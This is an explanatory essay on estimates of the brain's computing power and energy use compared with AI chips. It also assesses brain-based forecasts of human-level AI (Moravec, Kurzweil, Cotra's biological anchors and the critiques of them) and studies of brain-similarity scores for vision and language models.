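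Dario Amodei, who was also advising the project and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, suggested that dendrites might need little extra computation because most of what they do amounts to adding up the inputs on a branch and applying a simple rule to the total. Carlsmith worked through an example with 1,000 inputs, allowing one FLOP for each addition and ten for each use of the rule. A neuron without dendrites needs 1,010 FLOP, and one with ten branches of 100 inputs each needs 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more of these branches than inputs, so the total could grow at most about elevenfold.

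This reassurance holds only if the model already does arithmetic for every input at every moment. If it does arithmetic at a synapse only when a spike arrives, but has to update every dendritic branch each millisecond, including dendrites could multiply the computation it needs by 100 or even 1,000.

A simple model can also predict much of a neuron's behavior and still leave out something essential to its function. Similarly, someone could predict many features of a conversation, such as its common sounds, its pauses and who speaks next, without being able to produce one meaningful sentence. To know which details of a neuron a machine can leave out, we would need to know what the neuron's circuit is for, and nobody knows that for most of the brain.

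### Four ways to estimate the brain's computing power

Carlsmith wanted to know how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any intellectual task that a human brain can. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, summarises the four methods he tried. He trusts the mechanistic method most. It adds up the computation needed to model the signals that neurons send one another, and the main calculation is short:

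synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike

= (10^14 to 10^15) × (0.1 to 1) × (1 to 100)

= 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The firing rate is lower than many people assume. Some older estimates used 100 spikes per second, but spikes take energy, and one study calculated that an average of 1.8 per second for each neuron in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. For the last number, a single FLOP is enough to add a synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. Allowing 100 leaves room for complications, such as the way a spike's effect fades.

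A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for this, which again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. He thinks the same range could cover learning, though he is less sure. Other signals, such as chemicals that drift between cells, are mostly slower or less precise than spikes, so he expects them to add little to the computing power needed, even if they are important.

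The range could be too low. A simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, would make 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, and each update might take several FLOP. Dettmers compared a neuron to an entire image-recognition network and estimated about 10^21 FLOP/s. One estimate for simulating the behaviour of individual molecules in the brain is 10^43 FLOP/s. The range could also be too high, because groups of neurons often do much the same thing, and a machine might not need to model each neuron separately.

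The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scales up. Moravec chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye, and estimated that detecting edges and motion as it does would take 10^9 calculations per second. But the retina also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light, and networks that predict its output more fully seem to need at least 10,000 times as many.

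Carlsmith also tried the visual cortex, which processes what the eyes send to the brain. EfficientNet-B2, a network that classifies pictures, uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures per second, so keeping up with them takes 10^10 FLOP/s. For his middle estimate, he assumed that this task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain, and that doing it as well as a person would take 100 times as much computation as the network uses. The estimate for the whole brain is then

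10^10 × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s

He calls his assumptions "very made-up", and with other reasonable choices the answer could easily be 100 times lower or 30 times higher.

The limit method uses the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts is enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each operation erased eight bits, an ideal computer could perform about 10^21 operations per second. With the multiplication circuits in today's chips, which erase many more bits per operation, the maximum would be about 10^19. The brain may not work through anything like FLOP, and in theory a machine can compute while erasing very few bits, so these figures aren't a strict upper bound on what a computer would need to match the brain. Still, several experts told Carlsmith they were confident the true requirement is far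 lower.

The communication method compares how fast information moves in brains and computers. Christiano roughly estimated that the brain moves information no better than a V100, an AI chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020. The research group AI Impacts counted each spike arriving at a synapse as one message and applied the ratio of computation to communication that it found in eight supercomputers. Carlsmith didn't check either estimate in detail.

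| Method | Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes, synapses and neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Retina, edges and motion only | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional | Retina, networks that predict its output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional | Visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | Heat from erasing bits | Below about 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
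| Communication | One V100 chip | 10^14 or less |
| Communication | Eight supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He saw a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He warned that the experts who agreed to speak to him may have favoured low figures. The methods behind his estimates are also limited by many of the same gaps in neuroscience, so their rough agreement around 10^15 is weaker evidence than it seems.

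Carlsmith's comparison with an old bridge implies that none of these figures is a minimum. Christiano expected that, for at least some tasks, the brain uses most of its resources and its methods are nearly as efficient as possible. If so, the minimum for matching everything people can do would be nearer to the brain's figure, but Carlsmith didn't investigate this.

The figures also don't show what the brain is "equivalent" to. Suppose the old bridge is made of steel. We could estimate how many bricks would be enough to build another bridge that carries the same traffic, but it isn't clear what it would mean for the steel bridge to equal a certain number of bricks.

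### One chip, one data centre

A single AI chip can now exceed Carlsmith's best guess. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, performs about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, which is twice his figure. Data centres with 100,000 such chips are no longer exceptional, and each can perform about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. That is 200,000 times his best guess and about a fifth of the most he thought a computer was likely to need.

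Comparing memory gives a different result. A B200 can hold about 190 gigabytes. Storing one byte for each synapse would take 100 to 1,000 terabytes, or roughly 500 to 5,000 chips. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store all the synaptic weights, so his program regenerated the connections at every step. A chip also does no useful work while waiting for data. One B200 may therefore match the brain in arithmetic but fall far short of it in memory, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either comparison.

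It is also unclear how much hardware to count for each AI system. Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for each token, at roughly two FLOP per parameter. Writing 50 tokens per second then takes about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, around a three-hundredth of Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. The data centre that runs such a model may perform far more computation than a brain, but divides it among thousands of conversations. AI can therefore look close to the brain or far from it, depending on whether we count the whole data centre or one conversation.

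Matching the brain's hardware, however we count it, doesn't provide the software. The K computer, which Shulman and Bostrom used in their 2012 estimates, performed 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. Nobody could have made it write a good essay on a subject the user chose, because nobody had yet found the methods behind today's language models. A B200 has the same computing speed whether it runs a language model from 2020 or one from 2026, but the newer model can solve far harder problems.

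Carlsmith notes that a lack of computing power doesn't seem to have held back simulations of the roundworm *C. elegans* either. Simulating its 302 neurons takes very little computing power.

Even complete access to a system may not reveal its software. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated a 6502 microprocessor, a chip found in early home computers, and could observe and change every part of it. They studied it with methods neuroscientists use on brains and found interesting patterns, but the methods didn't explain how the chip processes information, which its designers fully understand.

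AI developers don't have to discover the brain's software, since training can produce software that nobody knows how to write by hand. But training takes much more computation than running the finished system, and it also needs suitable data and a method that works. Carlsmith estimated the computation needed to run a system as capable as the brain, not the amount needed to find one, so forecasts based on these estimates need further assumptions.

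### Twenty watts

People often use the brain's low power consumption to argue that AI is far behind. A B200 chip draws about 1,000 watts, as much as 50 brains at 20 watts each. In a data centre, 100,000 of these chips draw 100 megawatts, as much as five million brains, not counting cooling. In about two minutes, the chips use as much energy as one brain does in twenty years.

Some of this difference comes from comparing one person with a data centre that may be answering thousands of people at once, or training a model that its owner can later copy many times. A fair comparison would measure the energy that a person and a machine use to do the same work equally well, and the answer would depend on the work. For example, a solar-powered pocket calculator uses less than a thousandth of a watt and does long division better than any person.

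The common claim that brains compute far more efficiently than chips also depends on where the true figure lies in Carlsmith's range, which spans a factor of 10,000. A B200 performs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per joule of energy (one watt for one second). If matching the brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain does the equivalent of 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, which makes it 25 times as efficient as the chip. If it takes 10^17 FLOP/s, the brain is 2,500 times as efficient, but if 10^13 is enough, the chip is four times as efficient as the brain.

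The brain shows that a system can have human intelligence on 20 watts, so AI could probably be made much more efficient. But the saving might come from better hardware rather than a better way of thinking. For example, the brain stores and processes information in the same place, while chips use a lot of energy moving data to and from memory. Chips that copied this feature could run a model on less electricity without changing its answers.

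Power consumption matters more for cost. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a B200 uses about ten cents of electricity an hour. If one chip could run a system that did a skilled person's work at the same speed, the electricity would cost far less than that person's wages, even though the chip used 50 times as much power as their brain. If the system needed 10,000 chips, the electricity alone would cost about $1,000 an hour, and few people would use it for ordinary work.

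## How well did forecasts based on the brain turn out?

Several forecasters have used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Some of the predicted dates have passed and others are close, so we can use them to test the argument from size. Each forecast combines a guess about how much computation human-level AI needs, based on the brain, with a guess about how soon computers will provide it, based on trends in technology. An error in either guess could make the date wrong.

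### Waiting for the hardware

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled up from the retina to the whole brain and concluded that a humanlike computer needs 10^13 operations per second. He predicted that, if hardware kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Both milestones came early, since Virginia Tech built a supercomputer that fast out of 1,100 Apple computers for about $5 million in 2003, and Sony began selling a $500 games console with the same speed in 2020, but neither machine had anything like human intelligence.

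People disagree about how much this counts against Moravec. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) treats 2010 as his date for human-level AI. Commenters who checked Moravec's book replied that 2010 and 2030 were dates for the hardware, and that he expected machines to surpass people in every important way within about 50 years, by 2038. On that reading, his forecast could still come true. But it would then include decades for developing the software, and his comparison with the retina can't be used to estimate how long that takes.

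Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 operations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, all used 200 times per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to match this in 2023. That was too early, since a B200 chip performs only a tenth as many operations per second and costs tens of thousands of dollars. His estimate for the brain was probably too high as well. With the firing rates that Carlsmith uses, the same multiplication gives a figure at least 200 times lower. Despite these problems with the calculation, Kurzweil's date of 2030 for human-level intelligence may turn out to be about right.

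In 2015, Dettmers used the brain to argue for the opposite conclusion, that a technological singularity (a runaway advance driven by machines smarter than people) was unlikely this century. He thought Kurzweil relied on outdated neuroscience and overestimated how fast computing power would grow. He estimated that the brain performs at least 10^21 FLOP/s, 50,000 times Kurzweil's estimate.

Much of the century remains, but Dettmers's estimate of the brain's computing power no longer makes AI look remote. A data centre with 100,000 B200 chips already reaches a fifth of it. More importantly, language models such as Kimi K2 can write essays and working programs with far less computing power. Even if Dettmers is right about the brain, his estimate was a poor guide to what AI could do ten years later.

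### From running a brain to training one

Moravec and Kurzweil compared computers with a brain at work. Training a network takes far more computation than running it, so Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the computation needed for training instead. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she tried to predict when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such AI might not match people at everything, though many readers treat her forecast as one about human-level AI.

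Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that her model combines two questions: how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and when somebody will be able to afford that much. In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she called the date when somebody can afford it a proxy, since transformative AI could come sooner or later. To estimate the computation, she used six quantities taken from biology, called biological anchors.

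The lifetime anchor is the simplest. It supposes that training a model takes about as much computation as a brain performs while its owner grows up:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

The speed is Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, and a billion seconds is about 32 years, roughly the time a person takes to become fully productive. Carlsmith's main range of speeds would give a total between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP.

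Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a little short of this total, but AI developers soon passed it. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, quotes a figure of about 2.5 × 10^24 for PaLM, a language model Google trained in 2022. Estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, are around 2 × 10^25, the equivalent of 20 lifetimes. Both models were well short of human level, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of the time.

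Cotra didn't expect one lifetime's worth of computation to be enough. By her count, GPT-3 had already trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the computer game StarCraft, on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Evolution may also have given babies useful expectations about faces, objects and language. She therefore multiplied the lifetime figure by 1,000. She then ruled out the smallest amounts, reasoning that companies could already afford them and would have built a transformative model if those amounts were enough. This raised her middle estimate to 10^28 FLOP.

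The three neural network anchors start from the brain's size. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times the brain's computation, or 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience, because human designs are often less efficient than natural ones. In the networks of 2020, that much computation went with about 3 × 10^14 parameters, which is close to the number of synapses in a brain. Larger networks also need more examples to learn from. By her reading of past experiments, a network with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples. The total is then

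training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

The length of an example depends on how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it is doing better or worse. A model that predicts the next word can be scored at once, but one that has to learn a new profession might have to act for months first. Cotra called this length the effective horizon. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and said it was her biggest source of uncertainty. Her three versions use typical horizons of 32 seconds, about nine hours and one year.

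The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized computation but replaces the number of parameters with the number of bytes in the human genome, about 750 million. Evolution searched only through short genomes that grow into brains, rather than through all possible brains, and researchers might be able to do something similar. Cotra was sceptical. A mouse's genome is about as long as ours, so on this anchor it should have cost only about $2 million to train a model that could pick up new video games as quickly as a person. Researchers had tried to build such models and failed. Genome length is also an odd measure of sophistication. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* notes that the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times as long as ours.

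The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra took the typical animal to be a nematode, a tiny worm like *C. elegans*, and assumed that 10^21 of them were alive at any time:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Shulman and Bostrom's cheapest rerun of evolution comes to about the same total, although they counted insects.

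| Anchor | Middle estimate of training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | not estimated | 10% |

Cotra used the brain to come up with the anchors, but no fact about the brain determined how to weight them. She set the weights by her own judgement of how plausible each anchor is.

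### From an amount to a date

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. At that price, the computation in the medium-horizon anchor would have cost around 3,000 times what the world produces in a year. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap. The price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, and better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. Combining these trends with the weighted anchors gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

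Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tested these results in 2022 by changing the weights, the expected spending and several of the trends at once. This moved the middle date only from 2052 to about 2065. It made him nervous that four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, even though the amounts of computation behind them differed enormously.

Exponential growth explains much of this agreement. If effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with gains from better algorithms, grows 3.6-fold a year, an anchor that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 moves the date by less than six years. Very different guesses about how much compute AI needs therefore give similar dates, so their agreement is little evidence that any of them is right.

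### Does the brain's computation constrain a machine?

Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the 1990s, thought that the whole approach was mistaken. He wrote his criticism as a dialogue with earlier forecasters, among them his own teenage self, who said in 1999 that the most realistic date for an AI that leaves humanity behind was 2020. (The dialogue's invented characters are less lucky, and mostly exist to be wrong.)

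Yudkowsky's main objection is that brains and AI systems use computation in very different ways, or in his words, "the resource gets consumed differently". A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, because we know enough about how brains and chips use energy to reject that comparison. Yudkowsky argued that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know so little about how either uses it.

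In his view, AI needs less computation as researchers learn more. A forecaster would have to know how fast that knowledge will grow and how much computation each advance will save, and biology provides neither figure. He also thought that estimates like the evolution anchor were bound to be too high, because a researcher who understands anything about minds can find a more efficient method than repeating half a billion years of evolution, starting from worms.

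Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors give a rough latest date for transformative AI, as he also argued on his blog, Cold Takes. If brute force could produce such AI with a certain amount of computation, somebody will probably have built it, by that route or a cheaper one, by the time that much computation is affordable. The argument still holds if the AI has a completely different design, since people would choose that design only if it were easier.

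He also explained why he took computation more seriously than power consumption. AI systems had improved as developers used more computation, and they had begun to manage tasks like recognising objects and speech as the amount of computation came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. He would have been interested in a forecast based on power if power consumption had shown the same pattern.

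This is a good answer to the comparison with watts because it relies on experience with AI systems, not just on their likeness to brains. But it also means that the brain provides only an upper limit, which can make it less reasonable to expect AI to take centuries but can't show that AI is still decades away. And it is a limit only if the brute-force method would work at some affordable scale, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that enlarging GPT-3's exact design would stop producing much improvement not far beyond GPT-3. Developers have since gone very far beyond GPT-3 with designs descended from it, although they have also changed the designs and the training.

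One of these changes, "mixture of experts", illustrates Yudkowsky's point about knowledge. In this technique, only some parts of a network process each token. Yudkowsky mentioned it as an example of something that might make training cheaper. He didn't expect it to succeed, but Kimi K2 uses it.

Yudkowsky also teased Open Philanthropy because its 2020 report put human-level AI around 2050, which fit the writer Charles Platt's observation that forecasters always put it thirty years away. Karnofsky answered that his own middle estimate was forty years. He added that if AI does arrive by the middle of the century, "a few decades" will have been a good answer for several decades. He thought Moravec's forecast looked impressive by that standard.

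### What happened after 2020

In 2022 Cotra moved her middle estimate earlier, to 2040. In 2026 Alexander reviewed her forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* and judged that a date in the 2050s was no longer plausible. He thought she had been right about a great deal, including that AI would keep improving as companies built larger data centres. He argued that her main error was underestimating how fast effective compute would grow. She had expected about 3.6-fold growth a year, but by Epoch AI's figures it was about 10.7-fold.

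Alexander described the distance her model had to cover as twelve orders of magnitude. The time needed to cover it at a constant rate is

years = 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

Counting from 2020, this would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, giving a date of 2042, or about 12 years at 10.7-fold, giving 2032. Cotra's own date was later than 2042 because she expected growth to slow down.

Most of the difference between Cotra's forecast and actual growth came from algorithms. Her rate implies that each year computation would grow about 2.8-fold and algorithms would become 1.3 times as efficient, for combined growth of about 3.6-fold. Computation alone actually grew 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms became 3 times as efficient. Her forecast of yearly growth was too low by a factor of about 3, the product of a factor of 2.3 from algorithms and 1.3 from computation. Computation grew faster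 than she forecast partly because companies ran training for longer, which her model left out.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months. She expected slower progress on transformative AI, since researchers can't directly practise on a task that no model can do yet. For the short-horizon anchor, she capped the total improvement by 2100 at about a hundredfold. If algorithms improved threefold each year, they would reach that cap in a little over four years.

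Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten depending on the task, and that progress is faster on hard tasks. For example, Paul Christiano compared the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship with a modern one, and found that modern software would have needed about a fiftieth of the computation to win. But the old program could hardly have reached the 2015 standard of play on any amount of hardware, so the software's contribution looks far larger when measured against that standard.

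The same problem affects the idea of effective compute. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, a researcher asked whether a 1960s chatbot could compete with GPT-3, however large the computer it ran on. If it couldn't, no amount of extra computation is equivalent to the progress since then. Cotra's anchors have the same weakness because they express what future AI requires as the amount of computation it would need using 2020 methods.

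Two other forecasters had already tried to correct the model. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the middle date from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's version and got 2030.

### Was the method sound?

Alexander thought the model might have worked as its designer intended. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, and using only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would hardly have changed the result. He also admitted that it might have been "just good luck".

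A 2026 rebuttal to his review argued that the forecast could not be defended by saying its extremes cancelled out. Suppose an economist forecasts growth of 2.5%, but gives a 10% probability to the Second Coming and another 10% to aliens sharing their technology. The two extremes might balance, but they would still be a reason to distrust how the economist reached the forecast. The rebuttal saw the evolution anchor as a similar reason for distrust, because more than 90% of its computation happens in nematodes, and what an individual worm computes has no obvious bearing on how people became intelligent.

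A rough estimate made by multiplying several guesses can work well when each guess is nearly right. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, their product will typically be wrong by a factor of less than five. But a single guess that has no connection with the answer can ruin the estimate, and averaging several such guesses doesn't help.

Counting the worms' useless computation is less of a problem if the anchor is an upper limit, because it raises the total, and a higher limit is still valid. Cotra expected engineers to need less computation than evolution did. But she also used 10^41 FLOP as the middle of a distribution. A middle estimate should be about as likely to be too high as too low, and including the worms biases it upward.

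Even the upper limit doesn't constrain forecasts much, because it can change by nineteen orders of magnitude depending on what it includes. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that Cotra's total leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt estimated the total from the energy available to living things and got upper bounds of 2 to 6 × 10^40 FLOP. They also collected other people's criticisms, some of which raised the figure as far as 10^60.

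The rebuttal also disputed that progress had followed the path Cotra described. OpenAI probably used less than ten times as much computation to train GPT-5 in 2025 as it had for GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the improvement came from letting models do more computation while answering, which the anchors don't measure. Alexander regarded this as a small deviation from a long trend, while his critic saw it as the kind of change in method that Yudkowsky had predicted.

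### How much of the error came from the brain?

The forecasts went wrong in different ways. Moravec forecast the hardware well, but a computer as fast as his estimate of the brain did not have human-level intelligence. The brain comparison failed there, or at least anyone who thought matching hardware was enough was wrong. Kurzweil was also wrong about the hardware. The error we can measure in Cotra's forecast is about how fast effective compute would grow, not about the brain.

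Correcting that error makes the date for crossing twelve orders of magnitude ten years earlier. At the growth rate she expected, an anchor would have to be too high by a factor of about 300,000 to shift the date as much. Alexander therefore reasonably attributes most of the known error to algorithms.

But his calculation relies on the twelve orders of magnitude being right. We can't check them without an undisputed case of human-level or transformative AI whose training we could compare with the anchors. Until then, the anchors could be almost right or wrong by more than the factor of 300,000, since they differ from each other by a factor of 10 trillion. Alexander also judges a date in the 2050s implausible by comparing Cotra's forecast with newer ones, which could be wrong too.

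If human-level AI arrives soon, that would not necessarily show that the anchors were right. The table shows how long it would take to reach each anchor from 10^23 FLOP, roughly the amount used to train GPT-3 in 2020, if growth stayed constant.

| Anchor | Years from 2020 at 3.6-fold growth | Years from 2020 at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 9 | 5 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 14 | 8 |
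| Genome | 19 | 10 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 21 | 11 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 27 | 15 |
| Evolution | 32 | 17 |

At the faster rate, all six anchors fall between 2025 and 2037. AI that arrived in 2028 would match the short-horizon anchor, and AI that arrived in 2035 would match the long-horizon one. The anchors are so close together that almost any date in that period would match one of them. A forecaster who knew nothing about the brain could also have done just as well by picking an amount of compute between 10^28 and 10^41 FLOP.

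The details inside the anchors would make a better test, but they are hard to score. Alexander judged the horizons using measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models and records how long people take over the tasks the models can complete. Models could already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, so he concluded that a horizon of seconds was too short for transformative AI. However, Cotra's horizon is how long it takes during training to find out whether a model is doing well, not how long the finished task takes. Developers train language models largely by having them predict the next token, which has a very short horizon, and the models now often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. This suggests that short-horizon training can do much to prepare models for long tasks, although developers also train them on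 longer problems.

Cotra's framework implied one prediction about its own time, that the best models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. Cotra saw no obvious conflict with the facts, and Alexander had no idea how to check. The comparison is difficult because GPT-3 could write a passable essay, which no mouse can do, but couldn't fly to a flower and find its way home, as a bee can.

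## If AI models' internal activity resembles the brain's, are they closer to human intelligence?

Comparing internal activity avoids the difficulty of comparing AI's abilities with an animal's, because researchers can give a brain and a network the same input and calculate how closely their activity matches. Papers call the resulting number brain alignment, neural predictivity or a brain score. If this number rose steadily as models became more capable, it might show how far they are from human-level intelligence.

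### How to calculate a brain-similarity score

The xcorr neuroscience blog post *How can a neural network be like the brain?* explains the usual way to compare a model with the brain. A person lies in a scanner and reads sentences, looks at pictures or listens to a story. Most studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. The researchers then give the model the same material and record its units' activity.

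No unit in the model corresponds to a particular voxel, so the researchers connect the two recordings with a linear map. For each voxel, they find the weighted sum of the model's unit activations that best matches the voxel's activity. They then use this map to predict the voxel's response to material not used in the fitting, and calculate the correlation between the predictions and the recorded responses.

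Even a perfect model wouldn't reach a correlation of 1, because scanners are noisy and a brain never responds in exactly the same way twice. Researchers therefore divide by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation that the recordings allow. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, estimated it by predicting each person's brain activity from everyone else's. The score is then

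brain-similarity score = correlation on new material ÷ noise ceiling

Suppose a model has only two units, A and B, and the best map for one voxel is 2 × A − B. The table shows the results for four new sentences.

| New sentence | Unit A | Unit B | Predicted activity | Recorded activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

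The predictions follow the general trend but get the order wrong within each pair, and their correlation with the recordings is 0.6. If other people's brains predict this voxel with a correlation of 0.75, the model's score is 0.6 ÷ 0.75 = 0.8. Real models have thousands of units in each layer. Researchers usually try several layers, average over many voxels and report the best layer.

Random numbers should score 0 and a brain compared with itself should score 1, but xcorr points out that scores in between, such as 0.8, are hard to interpret. The map also runs in only one direction, from the model to the brain. If some of the model's activity corresponds to nothing in the brain, the map can give it a weight near zero, so it hardly affects the score.

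### Networks that see better but match the brain less

In 2014 Dan Yamins and his colleagues compared artificial networks with neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps primates recognise objects. Networks that had learned only to name objects predicted these neurons better than networks trained directly on recordings of the neurons. Networks that were better at recognising objects also tended to predict the neurons better. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) reports that one study found a correlation of 0.92 between how well networks recognised objects and how well they predicted the neurons, though it was weaker among the best networks.

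Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, show that advances in AI have stopped producing better models of the brain, contrary to many researchers' hopes. They started with Brain-Score, a public leaderboard for models of the brain. Up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, more accurate networks also predicted inferotemporal neurons better, and the best accounted for about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Above 70%, more accurate networks predicted the neurons worse. These trends describe the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy, not the average ones.

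Linsley and his colleagues then tested hundreds of networks from a standard software library on another set of recordings, made while monkeys looked at different parts of the same pictures. They also compared the networks' accuracy with people's, using a version of ImageNet that five people had worked through in a year-long experiment. Of the networks, 111 (30%) reached human-level accuracy and four exceeded it. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' activity no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019, so by the brain-similarity score machine vision had made no progress between the two.

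Among the less accurate networks, those with more training data and higher accuracy matched the neurons better. Among the more accurate ones, differences in how well they matched were not explained by the number of parameters or layers, the variety of the training data, or the type of design.

A third comparison suggests a reason. In an online game called ClickMe, people marked the parts of a picture they considered important for recognising the object. Linsley and his colleagues compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The network that matched people most closely was well below the top accuracy, and it accounted for about half of the variation in their marks. More accurate networks relied more on other clues, such as background textures and labels in the picture.

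A defender of the score could argue that relying on these clues is a real weakness. A network that recognises an object partly by a watermark might do well on ImageNet but fail on photographs without one. The falling score would then be a useful warning that the networks recognise objects less well than their accuracy suggests. However, researchers would need to test the networks on pictures without watermarks to find out how serious the weakness is.

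The decline is also avoidable. In the 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues trained six networks to recognise objects using the same parts of each picture that people had marked. These networks predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons better than any of 135 others. This kind of training doesn't make a network less accurate. Developers can therefore make a network more similar to the brain without making it more accurate, or vice versa.

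Some evidence from vision fits better with the idea that more advanced networks are more like brains. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) compared different sizes of one network, DINOv3, with fMRI recordings of eight people looking at photographs. The average correlation was 0.096 for a network with 21 million parameters and 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion, an increase of only 11% for a network about fifty times larger. This study used people rather than monkeys, and a single family of networks rather than hundreds of designs, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the reversal.

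The apparent benefit of larger models can also depend on which layer of the model researchers use. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) describes experiments that used people's brain signals to identify which picture each person was looking at. Larger vision models made this easier when the researchers chose the best intermediate layer, but they weren't consistently better when the researchers used the final layer, as is common.

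A model can predict activity in the early visual areas well without being able to recognise objects. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that hand-designed filters predict activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, much better than trained networks do. These filters respond to edges of a particular angle and width, and can't recognise anything by themselves. For V2, the next area, a specially trained version of AlexNet, a network from 2012, ranks third among 450 models on the Brain-Score leaderboard.

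### Language models stop becoming more similar

Several earlier studies found that larger language models match the brain better. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, 2026) examines how large a model needs to be. It uses fMRI recordings of nine people listening to stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, and models from three families with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

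In all three families, similarity stopped rising at around 3 billion parameters. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 3-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models had the same average score, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.073 lower. The 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower than the 3-billion-parameter one, if there was any difference.

The researchers also compressed the models, either by storing each parameter less precisely (quantization) or by deleting the weights closest to zero (pruning). Deleting half the weights of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered its score only from 0.924 to 0.907, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

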